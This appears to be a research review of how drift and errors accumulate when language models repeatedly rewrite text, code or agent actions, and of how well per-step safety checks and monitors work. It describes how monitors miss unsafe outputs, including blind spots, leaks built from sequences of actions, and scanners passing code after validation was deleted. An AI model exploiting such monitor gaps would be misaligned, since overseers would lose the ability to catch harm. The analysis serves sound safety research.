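When L is exactly 1, the errors simply add up to Td. The next table shows how much depends on L.

| L | After 20 edits | After 50 edits | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8d | 9.9d | 10d |
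| 1 | 20d | 50d | none |
| 1.1 | 57d | 1,164d | none |

If L is below 1, the total drift is at most d/(1 − L). A developer who knew d and L could check whether every image that error-free edits would produce is further than this from any unsafe image. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially, although the actual errors may be smaller or partly cancel out.

The result assumes that the same L holds for every edit and every pair of images the loop might reach, but Hu and colleagues expect neural networks to behave this way only locally. Stronger guidance, a setting that makes the editor follow the instruction more closely, raises the value of L that their analysis allows. They did not measure L for any editor, and they describe the figures in their tables as hypothetical. The bound also covers only the distance between images, but a small visual change, such as a missing decimal point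 on a dosage label, can be dangerous.

When L is below 1, the shrinking that keeps errors small also erases the starting point. A loop that repeats the same edit and shrinks every difference pulls all images towards a single fixed point. If L is 0.9 and an image is 100 units away from that point, even an edit without errors must bring it to within 90 units, which means moving it by at least 10. An unusual image therefore changes a great deal, and two photographs that differ only in whether a bottle has a warning label become more and more alike.

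### Instructions that make a loop contract or explore

Whether a loop shrinks differences may depend on its instruction. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) compared two instructions on deepseek-r1:8b. One asked for a slightly more natural and fluent sentence with exactly the same meaning. The other asked the model to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Both loops started from the same sentence, about music's power to connect people across cultures and generations, and ran for 50 steps at a temperature of 0.8.

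Tacheny scored the similarity of sentences from 0 to 1, calibrated against human judgements. In the fluency loop, similarity between successive sentences averaged above 0.85, and similarity to the original levelled off at about 0.75. Tacheny calls this loop contractive because it stayed within one region of meaning. In the negation loop, similarity between successive sentences averaged below 0.5, similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2, and the text never settled into a stable group of similar sentences. Tacheny calls this loop exploratory. A third category, loops that alternate between distinct regions, did not occur.

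Even the fluency loop changed the meaning in small steps, although the model was instructed to preserve it each time. The original says that music has the power to connect people, but the final version says that it has done so for centuries. The loop also replaced "generations" with "time zones" and added a shared emotional experience that the original doesn't mention. Similar changes to a sentence about a medicine might turn "can relieve pain" into "has long relieved pain".

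The evidence for two distinct types of loop is thin. Tacheny concludes that the instruction, rather than the model, controls the behaviour, but the experiment used only one model, so it can't separate their effects. By contrast, Ko and Geiping found that debates between copies of a model end in a region characteristic of that model. The classification also depends on the threshold for grouping sentences. Tacheny's method divided the fluency loop into five successive groups with a strict threshold, but found only one group with a loose threshold.

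A single starting sentence also can't show whether the loop contracts, meaning that it brings different starting texts closer together. Sana and colleagues compared two starts using RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They started two chains from unrelated passages, updated both at the same position in each step with linked random choices, and counted the steps until the texts were identical. Below a temperature of roughly 1.5 to 2, the texts generally still differed after 10,000 steps. Above it, they quickly became identical, though longer texts required higher temperatures.

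## Does checking every step keep the whole run safe?

The loops described so far fed every output back into the model unchecked. A developer can instead check each output before feeding it back, for example with a classifier that rejects unsafe text. Researchers who work on robots and self-driving cars have proved that, under strict conditions, a run can never become unsafe if only safe outputs get through.

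### When the guarantee holds

Checking every step provably keeps the whole run safe under three conditions. The run must start in a safe state, the check must examine the full state and never pass an unsafe one, and the software must always have a safe alternative to use after a rejection. If the state at step t is safe, the state at step t+1 is either a proposal that passed the check or the safe alternative, so it is safe too. Since the run starts safe, every later state is safe, however many steps there are. This holds for any model, even one that proposes an unsafe output at every step.

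In a rewriting loop, the safe alternative to a rejected rewrite is simply the previous text, which has already passed the check. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that call tools such as search services. The software keeps a record of verified facts separate from the conversation. After each call, it checks the result's structure, types and range of values, and leaves the record unchanged if the result fails. The guarantee covers only what the check tests, so a well-formed but false result could still enter the record.

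Keeping things as they are can be unsafe. A car travelling at speed one metre from a wall has not crashed yet, but no available action will prevent the crash. The check must therefore also keep the car out of states where a crash is unavoidable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safe set as the largest set of acceptable states in which some action can always keep the system inside the set. Its ideal filter replaces an action only if that action could take the system out of the set. The paper proves that, with this filter in place, the system never leaves the set, whatever the learning program tries during training.

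The researchers tested two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal between pillars or drive in circles inside a walled square. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, such as a complete stop. With this filter, there were no violations on either task in five training runs. The other filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two training methods that had no filter. A safety classifier for text is more like the neural network filter than the simulation filter.

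*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) spells out the same induction for a filter that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. If the backup plan is to brake a car, the filter has to plan further ahead than the time the car takes to stop. Similarly, if an agent is moving a customer database between servers, the check would have to establish before the first deletion that the agent can either finish the move or undo it.

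### Where a filtered loop settles

Even a perfect check changes what a loop produces in the long run, and the change depends on what the software does after a rejection. Let S be the set of states that pass the check. The chance that a proposal from state x passes is

K(x,S) = Σ K(y|x), summed over all y in S

If the software keeps the current state after each rejection, moves between two different safe states have the same probabilities as before, and only the chance of staying put goes up. Suppose the original loop satisfied detailed balance, meaning that in the long run it moved from x to y as often as from y to x. This remains true for every pair of states in the safe set S. The new stationary distribution is then the old one, π, restricted to S and rescaled, so each safe state x has the share π(x)/π(S), where π(S) is the total long-run share of safe states in the original loop.

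Chains that satisfy detailed balance are called reversible, and the result can fail for chains that don't. *Jump Markov Chains and Rejection-Free Metropolis Algorithms* (Rosenthal, Dote and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three states in a ring. The chain moves clockwise with probability 3/4 and anticlockwise with probability 1/4, so it spends a third of its time in each state. If a check forbids the third state, the chain moves from the first state to the second with probability 3/4 and back with probability 1/4. It ends up spending a quarter of its time in the first state and three quarters in the second, although the two were equally common without the check. Sana and colleagues found that detailed balance fails for BERT and similar models. A tester therefore can't assume that deleting the unsafe texts from an unfiltered run shows what a filtered run would produce.

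The software could instead sample the model again until a proposal passes. The probability of moving from x to y then becomes K(y|x)/K(x,S). To get the long-run share of each state, we multiply its share under the keep-the-current-state rule by K(x,S) and rescale so the shares add up to 1. For a reversible loop, the share is therefore proportional to π(x) × K(x,S). A state from which most proposals fail gets less weight than under the keep-the-current-state rule, because the loop no longer stays there after each failure. The multiplication also works without detailed balance, by the same calculation Rosenthal and colleagues use for chains that skip repeated states.

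Mathematicians know these two rules from the problem of picking random points inside a shape. *In-and-Out* (2024) describes a "ball walk", which draws a random point near the current one and stays put if that point lies outside the shape. In the long run it covers the shape evenly. A "speedy walk" always draws a point inside the shape, and its long-run distribution is slightly uneven. *Improved quantum volume estimation with transducers and amortized quantum walks* (2026) points out that the ball walk can be very slow because it gets stuck in corners. A rewriting loop that keeps the current text whenever a proposal fails can be slow for the same reason. If only one proposal in 100 passes, the text changes once every 100 rounds on average.

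A third rule is to end the run at the first rejection. The states of the surviving runs then approach a quasi-stationary distribution, which stays the same from one step to the next when only the runs that survive are counted. Once the survivors reach this distribution, the chance of ending is the same at every step. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) covers this theory, which describes animal populations that will eventually die out but may fluctuate for a long time first. The survey also shows that some processes settle into this distribution before they typically end, while others do not.

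Finally, the software might hide an unsafe output from the user but still feed it back to the model. *A Short Proof of a Convex Representation for Stationary Distributions* (2022) covers a chain that an observer sees only while it is in S. The visible states follow the unchecked loop's stationary distribution restricted to S, with or without detailed balance. The loop still spends as much time in unsafe states as it did without the check.

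A small example shows how much the rules differ. At each step, a plain text becomes borderline with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays plain. A borderline text becomes plain with probability 0.2 or unsafe with probability 0.6, and otherwise stays borderline. An unsafe text becomes borderline with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays unsafe. Without a check, the loop spends a third of its time in each state. The table shows what happens when a perfect check rejects every unsafe text.

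| After a rejection, the software | Plain | Borderline |
|---|---|---|
| hides the text but feeds it back (visible texts only) | 50% | 50% |
| keeps the previous text | 50% | 50% |
| asks again until a text passes | 71% | 29% |
| ends the run (surviving runs only) | 77% | 23% |

Under the last rule, about 14% of the remaining runs end at each step once they have settled. Of the runs that start with a plain text, 27% survive ten steps. A developer who examined only the surviving runs would find few borderline texts, mainly because runs that produced such texts tended to end.

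### How misses add up

Classifiers for text are not exact. Let e be the chance that an unsafe output gets past the check in a given step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one miss in T steps is

1 − (1 − e)^T

If each step independently has a probability e = 0.001 of failing, a 1,000-step run has a 63% chance of at least one failure. Keeping that chance below 1% would require e to be about one in 100,000.

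The steps of a loop are unlikely to be independent, because each output becomes the next input. Suppose the check misses something at every step in one run out of 1,000 and misses nothing in the other 999. The average miss rate is still 0.001 per step, but only 0.1% of runs contain a miss. If each 1,000-step run instead contains exactly one miss, at a random step, the miss rate is the same but every run is affected. In general, for an average miss rate of e per step over T steps, the chance of at least one miss in a run lies between e and the smaller of Te and 1. If misses cluster, the independence formula can therefore greatly overstate the risk of a harm that needs only one miss, such as publishing a password.

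Clustering has the opposite effect on a harm that needs many misses. A fraud might take ten unsafe actions in a row, each of which gets through 1% of the time. If the actions are independent, the chance that all ten get through is one in 10^20. But if 1% of runs enter a condition in which every unsafe action gets through, the chance is 1%. A loop might enter such a condition because the first unsafe action becomes part of the model's input, where it appears as normal behavior.

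The safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) depends on this kind of clustering being rare. The paper proposes a model that predicts how likely each action is to cause harm, and software that withholds the action or falls back on a safe option when the risk is too high. It proves, under assumptions about training, that the training process is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many queries. The result covers only harms that require such coordination, not those caused by honest, isolated mistakes, so it offers no protection against a long run in which a single miss is enough to cause harm.

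The value of e can also change during a run, even if the check catches the same share of unsafe outputs throughout. Suppose the check misses a share m of unsafe outputs and passes all safe ones, and the software asks again after each rejection. If a share u of the model's proposals is unsafe, the share of accepted outputs that are unsafe is

um/(1 − u + um)

Suppose the check misses 1% of unsafe proposals (m = 1%). When 10% of proposals are unsafe, about 0.1% of accepted outputs are unsafe. If the loop drifts until 99% of proposals are unsafe, about half of accepted outputs are unsafe. Asking the model again after a rejection makes this worse, because each new attempt is another chance for the check to miss an unsafe proposal.

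### A loop with a blind spot

Misses are especially likely to cluster when the check can't detect a whole category of unsafe text. In the next example, a text is safe, detectably unsafe, or unsafe in a way that the check never detects. The table gives the probabilities of the model's proposals.

| Current text | Safe | Detectable | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Undetected | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

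The check rejects every detectable case, and the software asks again until a proposal passes. From a safe text, the chance that the next accepted text is undetected and unsafe is 0.01/0.98, or about 1.02%. From an undetected unsafe text, the chance of returning to safety is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.26%. The long-run share of undetected unsafe texts is therefore

0.0102/(0.0102 + 0.0526) ≈ 16%

If the run starts from a safe text, this share is 1% after one step, 7.8% after ten and 15.6% after fifty. As in the two-state loops, testing single rewrites of safe texts would show only the 1% figure.

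The share is so high because an undetected unsafe text tends to lead to another one. If it led to a safe text with probability 0.45 and to another undetected one with probability 0.50, the long-run share would be only 2%. A better check would also lower the share. If the check caught half of the unsafe texts it now misses when the previous text was safe, the share would fall to 9%.

The example also shows that an accuracy score can mislead. The check catches two of every three unsafe proposals when the current text is safe, but only about one in 19 when the current text is unsafe and undetected. The check itself is unchanged. Its catch rate falls because most unsafe proposals made from an undetected unsafe text are of the kind it can't detect.

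Ending the run at the first rejection would not solve the problem. About one run in ten would still reach step 100 without a rejection, and in about 12% of those runs the text at that step would be unsafe but undetected. A long run without rejections is therefore weak evidence of safety if there are kinds of unsafe text that the check misses.

### Inputs on which nobody tested the check

A drifting loop may also produce texts unlike those developers used to measure the check's accuracy. Researchers have studied a version of this problem in imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) trained programs to play two video games, including the racing game Super Tux Kart, from screen images and an expert's actions.

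Standard methods assume that a program will get the same kinds of input in use as in training. A program that learns to steer a kart from a human expert breaks this assumption, because its actions affect its next input. A small error may take the kart to the edge of the track, where the expert never drove, so the program has no example of how to get back. Ross and Bagnell show that the resulting loss in performance relative to the expert can grow with the square of the number of steps.

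Suppose a program makes an error in one of every 1,000 familiar situations. If errors had no later effects, we would expect 0.1 errors in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. Now suppose the first error takes the program into unfamiliar situations, where it gets every remaining step wrong. The expected number of errors is then 4.9 in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200. Doubling the run almost quadruples the number of errors, because a first error is more likely to occur and, on average, more steps follow it.

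This is a worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews later work and reports that, when states and actions are discrete, errors grow at most quadratically with the length of the run. A different training objective can remove the penalty for longer runs. In continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, errors can grow exponentially, and changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent this. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the discrete results are probably the closer comparison.

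The comparison with a safety check is also imperfect because a program that steers a kart determines its own next input, whereas a check only accepts or rejects what the model proposes. But if the check misses an unsafe text, that text still becomes the model's next input. And the developers' test set may contain few texts like those the loop produces after fifty rounds. The check could do worse on such texts than on the test set, or it could do better, for example if the loop drifts towards bland prose that is easy to classify. Its accuracy on ordinary texts doesn't show which will happen.

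Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, aim for a program that performs well on the inputs its own behaviour produces. The equivalent for a safety check is to run the loop for as many steps as it will run in use, and to measure how well the check works on outputs from the late steps. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly recommends testing robots on complete tasks, because errors on recorded examples do not show whether a robot can keep making progress.

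Changes outside the loop can create the same mismatch. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated cars to merge into traffic whose density and aggressiveness could change between episodes. When conditions had a 30% chance of changing before each episode, cars without a safety constraint collided in 17.5% of cases. A constraint fixed in advance reduced this to 6.7%, which was still far more than the 0.2% for a system that adapted its constraint to current and predicted traffic. The comparison doesn't include stable traffic, so we can't tell how much of the 6.7% was due to changing conditions.

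### Checks that compare each output with the last one

Some checks test for change instead of content. For example, a program might accept a rewrite only if its meaning is close enough to that of the previous text. Let d be a measure of distance between texts, and suppose that the check accepts a rewrite only if

d(x(t), x(t+1)) ≤ δ

After T steps, the text can be as far as Tδ from the original, even though every rewrite passed its check. This is the drift bound from the image-editing example with L = 1.

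How far the text moves depends on whether the changes tend in one direction. Suppose that each rewrite of a warning makes it either slightly stronger or slightly weaker. If both are equally likely, the warning will typically be about ten small changes away from the original after 100 rewrites. If 60% of the rewrites weaken it, it will be a net 20 changes weaker on average. This small bias matters more the longer the loop runs. After 1,000 rewrites, the typical distance would be about 32 changes without the bias and 200 with it.

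A leaflet might begin with "Never drink alcohol while taking this medicine." Successive rewrites could change "Never drink" to "Do not drink", then to "Avoid drinking", then say that it is best to avoid alcohol, and finally that some patients prefer to avoid it. A reader who compared only neighbouring versions might accept each change as a matter of style, but would probably reject the last version after seeing the first.

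In Tacheny's fluency loop, a check that required a similarity of at least 0.8 to the previous sentence would have passed a typical step, even though the text's similarity to the original ended up below 0.8.

Comparing every version with the original solves this problem, but the result still depends on how distance is measured. A leaflet that has lost the word "not" may be very similar to the original by most measures.

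### Constraints on the whole sequence

A sequence of outputs or actions can break a rule even when no single one does. An agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to email customers. If it reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary to a customer, it has leaked the contents. A check that examines only the current action can't distinguish this email from a harmless one unless the email shows where its contents came from.

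The induction proof still works if the state includes the relevant history. In this case, the software could add a marker that records whether the agent has read a confidential file, and block external emails once the marker is set. The rule about a sequence then becomes a rule about single states. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) develops a general version for control systems. It treats a history as failed once no future actions could satisfy the rule, and its filter tests each proposed action together with the history so far. Such a guarantee can be restrictive in practice, since an agent that has opened one confidential file could not send any external email for the rest of the session, even to confirm a meeting.

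A less rigid option is to give a language model the history and have it judge each proposed action. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a guard model that receives the user's request, the available tools, all earlier actions and their results, and the agent's next proposed action. This is enough information to recognise a leak, but the guard can still make mistakes, so the induction proof does not apply.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, measured how much a check misses when it judges each step separately. They gave 40 office and programming tasks to an agent based on Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment, and recorded 357 traces (complete logs of the agent's actions), which averaged about eight steps each.

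For each step, the researchers recorded the most sensitive data the agent had accessed so far, the most powerful type of tool it had used, and whether its latest action could be undone. Twelve rules turned this record into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". For instance, a trace counted as violated if the agent had accessed sensitive data and used the network in a way it couldn't reverse. The researchers then used 285 traces to estimate the probabilities of moving between levels. Their monitor uses these probabilities to raise an alarm when a violation within the next few steps is likely enough.

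The monitor was compared with a smaller model, Claude Haiku, which judged each action with no memory of earlier ones. On the remaining 72 traces, the judge caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe traces. The monitor caught 94.7%, with false alarms on 11.8%, and gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. Showing the judge the three most recent actions as well did not help much, since it then caught 57.9% of violations but raised false alarms on 47.1% of safe traces.

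The comparison favours the monitor. The same rules defined both the monitor's risk levels and what counted as a violation, so the judge was scored against a definition the monitor already used. The rules also did not take an email's content into account. If the agent read customer records and then sent a summary without personal details, the trace still counted as a violation, and a judge that correctly approved the email would have been marked as missing it. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the number of violations in communication tasks.

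They also report that every agent would eventually commit a violation if it ran forever without supervision. This follows from how they define the states. The records of data access and tool use can only go up, the estimated chain always has some chance of moving to a higher risk level, and it can never leave "violated". Any finite chain with these properties eventually reaches "violated", however small the chance of moving up at each step. The chance of a violation within a limited number of steps is more useful, and it varies widely. In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest risk level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging tasks, the chance was below 5% from every level.

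A statistical test also rejected the Markov assumption that the next risk level depends only on the current one. A model that used only the current level predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 83.6% for a model that used the last three. This mattered little for raising alarms, since a version of the monitor that used the last two levels had the same detection and false-alarm rates.

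The biggest difficulty is that the monitor also knew which category each task belonged to, and the categories differed enormously.

| Task category | Traces | Traces with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that ignored the agent's actions and raised an alarm on every communication or data-handling task would do almost as well as the monitor. Across the 357 traces, it would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and raise false alarms on 20 of 171 safe traces (11.7%), which are almost the same rates as the monitor's. The experiment therefore shows that a judge without memory missed many of these violations, but it doesn't show that the monitor did better because it modelled the sequence of actions.

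## What happens to text that a language model rewrites many times?

A check at each step matters most when a loop drifts towards something the check should reject. Unchecked loops drift in different directions depending on what they rewrite. In telephone-game experiments by Perez and colleagues, toxicity fell to near zero within a few rewrites. In experiments on computer code, by contrast, secure programs acquired security flaws as a model repeatedly made changes meant to improve them.

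### The telephone-game experiments

Perez and colleagues told six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B, to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write an original one, or continue it. The 20 starting texts were five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments. Each model ran every combination of instruction and starting text five times for 50 steps, giving 1,800 chains. Software scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

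One starting text was an angry comment by a Vietnam veteran, who called a former friend an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 steps with GPT-3.5, the "rephrase" loop had turned it into a firm but civil note ending the friendship. The "take inspiration" loop produced an appeal for authentic relationships, and the "continue" loop produced a tribute to a friend who had died. All three texts are polite, but only the note is still about the quarrel.

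To measure attractors, the researchers plotted each chain's final score against its starting score and fitted a straight line:

final = I + s × initial

The slope s is the share of an initial difference between two texts that remains after 50 steps. If s is between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly converges to the attractor's position, I/(1 − s), where I is the line's intercept. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. If the line is flat, the strength is 1, because every chain ends at the same score on average, wherever it started.

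For example, if I is 0.018 and s is 0.1, the attractor's position is 0.018/0.9 = 0.02, and its strength is 0.9. A text that starts with a toxicity of 0.8 would have an expected toxicity of 0.098 after 50 steps and about 0.028 after 100, because every 50 steps remove 90% of the remaining distance to the attractor.

The method can find only one attractor per line. In the two Llama models, positivity scores split into two clusters, so the line may place the attractor between them, where few texts end up. For toxicity, the slope depends heavily on the five social media comments, because those were the only texts the researchers chose to cover a range of toxicity. A repeat with 100 starting texts on Llama3-8B gave similar results.

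### What happened to toxicity

Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties. On the scale from 0 to 1, they were about 0.25 stronger than those for positivity and difficulty, and about 0.36 stronger than those for length.

Looser instructions also produced stronger attractors. Averaged over all properties, attractors were about 0.14 stronger for "take inspiration" and about 0.32 stronger for "continue" than for "rephrase". In a further experiment, the researchers varied only how much Llama3-8B was allowed to change the text, from "very minor" to "radical" changes. More freedom again meant stronger attraction for every property except length. The model's default distribution seems to matter most when the instruction gives the model the most freedom.

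A one-step test could also lead a developer to choose the wrong model for a long loop. In the "take inspiration" loops, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. The choice would have mattered little in this case, since the estimated attractors of any two models probably lay within 0.01 of each other.

The toxicity classifier measures only rudeness, so a false accusation in a calm tone would score low. Alarming content can also survive in polite wording. To test this, Acerbi and Stubbersfield had a language model summarise stories from earlier experiments on people (*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, 2023). According to a review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, the model shared many of people's biases about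 what to pass on. People favour negative over positive information, social over non-social information, and details that fit a stereotype over details that don't.

By contrast, human raters in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* found that emotions stayed stable across retellings. The methods may explain the difference, since Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which original details survived, while the raters judged whole retellings, including anything the model had invented. A model could keep a story's threatening details and add others that balance its mood.

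### What newer models keep and lose

The models in the telephone-game experiments date from 2023 and 2024. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran similar chains on a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, with 100 steps and 100 runs per text. They measured emotional intensity, not toxicity, using five versions of a post about changing jobs. On a scale from 1 to 7, the most intense version fell from 6.75 to 3.65 and the next most intense from 5.05 to 1.50. The newer model also toned down intense language, although the five versions did not end at the same level.

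The researchers told each AI agent to share the important parts of a text with the next one, so each step worked more like a summary than a paraphrase. A 195-word news article about library renovations shrank to about 50 words. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details the researchers tracked survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Hedges, such as a councilman's remark that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. Readers rated texts from the end of these chains as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

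The chains also made the texts sound more equally confident. Ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners initially ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, with confidence scores between 2.4 and 7.2 out of 10. After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found a more one-sided drift when models paraphrased single sentences from radiology reports. A Claude 4.5 model made 20% of the sentences sound more certain than the original after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A language model rated the changes, and its ratings matched the consensus of human annotators better than the average annotator's did, though the annotators often disagreed. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced but did not eliminate the distortion.

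The two findings may be compatible. Belem and colleagues chose half of their radiology sentences for containing tentative expressions such as "suggests", and rewriting that moves text towards moderate confidence would make those sentences sound more certain. Either way, repeated rewriting that makes an insult milder can also make a possible diagnosis sound definite.

Facts can change completely while the tone stays neutral. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. When Llama-3.1-8B translated the item into Thai and back, by the tenth round a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By the fiftieth, the bus had instead received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it.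 By the hundredth, the compensation went to a small car.

When the same model repeatedly translated news articles into another language and back, the articles lost factual accuracy about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French. Lower temperatures and stricter instructions slowed the loss. These rates do not apply to ordinary paraphrasing, because translation introduces errors that rewriting in English would not.

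Even without translation, repeated rewriting damages fine detail more than the gist. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times, and the researchers trained prediction programs on each round's notes. The programs stayed about as accurate at predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but became steadily less accurate at assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on finer detail.

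### Loops that settle into a few wordings

Language models often make fewer changes to a text after a few rounds of rewriting. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), models repeatedly refined scientific abstracts. They made most of their edits in the first few rounds, and later edits mainly adjusted punctuation, hyphenation and phrasing.

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* measured how closely paraphrases return to earlier wordings. Over 15 rounds, the researchers compared each text with the one from two steps before. Their score is

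τ = 1 − average distance between T(i) and T(i−2)

where T(i) is the text after i rounds, and the distance is the share of characters that one would have to change. In English, τ was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score highly, but direct comparisons showed that the even-numbered texts resembled one another, as did the odd-numbered ones. A sentence about the filibuster, for example, switched between a "safeguard" against "dominating the minority" and a "protection" against "overpowering the minority".

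The researchers think these cycles occur because paraphrasing can be undone. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B, so a model can easily return to A. Translation, polishing and changes of formality produced similar cycles. The pattern persisted when the researchers picked one of four instructions at random each round, and when they alternated between four models.

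The method makes the text more likely to settle, because at each step the program generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. In Geng and colleagues' loops, the variety of sentences could rise or fall, depending on the input and the model. With a τ of 0.8, up to about a fifth of the characters can differ, so these cycles are usually approximate.

A loop can settle after it has lost something important, which matters for safety. Once a hedge or a condition has disappeared, the next call has no record of it, and later rewrites may only change the wording of what remains. A tester can therefore learn a lot from the first 20 steps, but may miss slower changes. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains about data privacy, the share of instructional language, such as "ensure" and "prioritize", grew gradually from 1.1% to 3.1% over 100 steps, although the original text had only described different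 views.

### Code that becomes less secure

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten programs in C and Java that handled tasks such as storing passwords and checking user permissions. Analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no security flaws in the programs. GPT-4o then revised each program ten times in a row without human edits, under one of four instructions: add features, improve efficiency, improve security, or simply improve the code.

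The average program had 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three. In one chain where the model was asked for better performance, the first revision removed a check that kept the program within its allotted memory. Under the security instruction, 27% of revisions made the program more secure, mostly in the first three rounds, but new and subtler flaws later outweighed these gains.

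Some of the figures are hard to verify. The abstract reports a 37.6% increase in critical flaws after five rounds, but the results don't include the figures needed to derive it. The total of 387 flaws fits the averages only if a flaw that persists through several versions is counted once. The programs became more complex, and more complex programs had more flaws, so the added complexity explains part of the increase. However, more rounds still predicted more flaws after the researchers controlled for complexity.

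In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 24 programs in Python and Java. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of 96 chains had more flaws than at the start. The first column of figures in the table shows the flaws that Shukla and colleagues found, and the second shows the share of Chen and colleagues' chains that ended with more flaws.

| Instruction in every round | Flaws found (2025) | Chains that got worse (2026) |
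|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Improve efficiency | 124 | 38.2% |
| Improve in general | 67 | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 28.6% |

The four percentages are probably approximate, because they average 41.0% rather than 43.7% even though each instruction had the same number of chains. Still, in both experiments the damage was greatest when the model had to add features and least when it had to improve security.

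The results for newer models are less alarming. For these models, Chen and colleagues counted only critical and high-severity flaws. The number of such flaws had risen after ten rounds in 10.5% of chains with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The average number per program hardly changed, rising by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano and falling by 0.01 for Claude and 0.13 for DeepSeek. The GPT-4o figure covers flaws of every severity, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference is due to better models.

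Checking the code after every round did not solve the problem. The researchers had a scanner examine each of GPT-5-Nano's revisions and reject any with new flaws. By the scanner's own measure, no chain got worse. But a separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed the final programs and found that 20.8% of chains had more hidden security problems than at the start, compared with 12.5% without the scanner. In one case, GPT-5-Nano was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated user input, which broke none of the scanner's rules.

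Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan may encourage larger and riskier revisions. The evidence is weak, because a check that combined the scanner with functional tests gave 12.5%, the same as no check. The safer conclusion is that the scanner could not detect some problems and did not reduce them.

Flaws might also accumulate because models imitate the code in front of them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents write less secure code when related code in the project is insecure, and that the effect grows with the amount of insecure code. The experiments test only a single step, so accumulation over many steps is a prediction. In terms of the two-state loop, an unsafe state would make the next state more likely to be unsafe.

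A model that stopped once the code was good enough would avoid much of this risk, but current agents rarely stop. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to refactor 60 small projects ten times each, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does. Most of the improvement in quality came in the first round, yet the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. The researchers did not measure security, but each unnecessary edit could remove a safeguard.

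Repetition can also improve security when each round brings in new information. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) had five open code models write programs for 1,404 tasks and revise them three times, with a scanner's findings in the prompt. The share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4%, with most of the gain in the first round. The same scanner provided both the feedback and the scores, so some of the gain may come from satisfying the scanner rather than from more secure code.

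### Why rudeness might fade while flaws accumulate

One hypothesis is that training has shaped models' defaults for rudeness more than their defaults for secure code. Developers have long trained models to avoid insults, and a model that is polite by default would make rude texts more polite as it rewrites them. If a model's default code often contains flaws, the same drift towards the default would make a flawless program worse. About 29% of the first attempts in the experiment by Datta and colleagues counted as insecure, which is consistent with this hypothesis.

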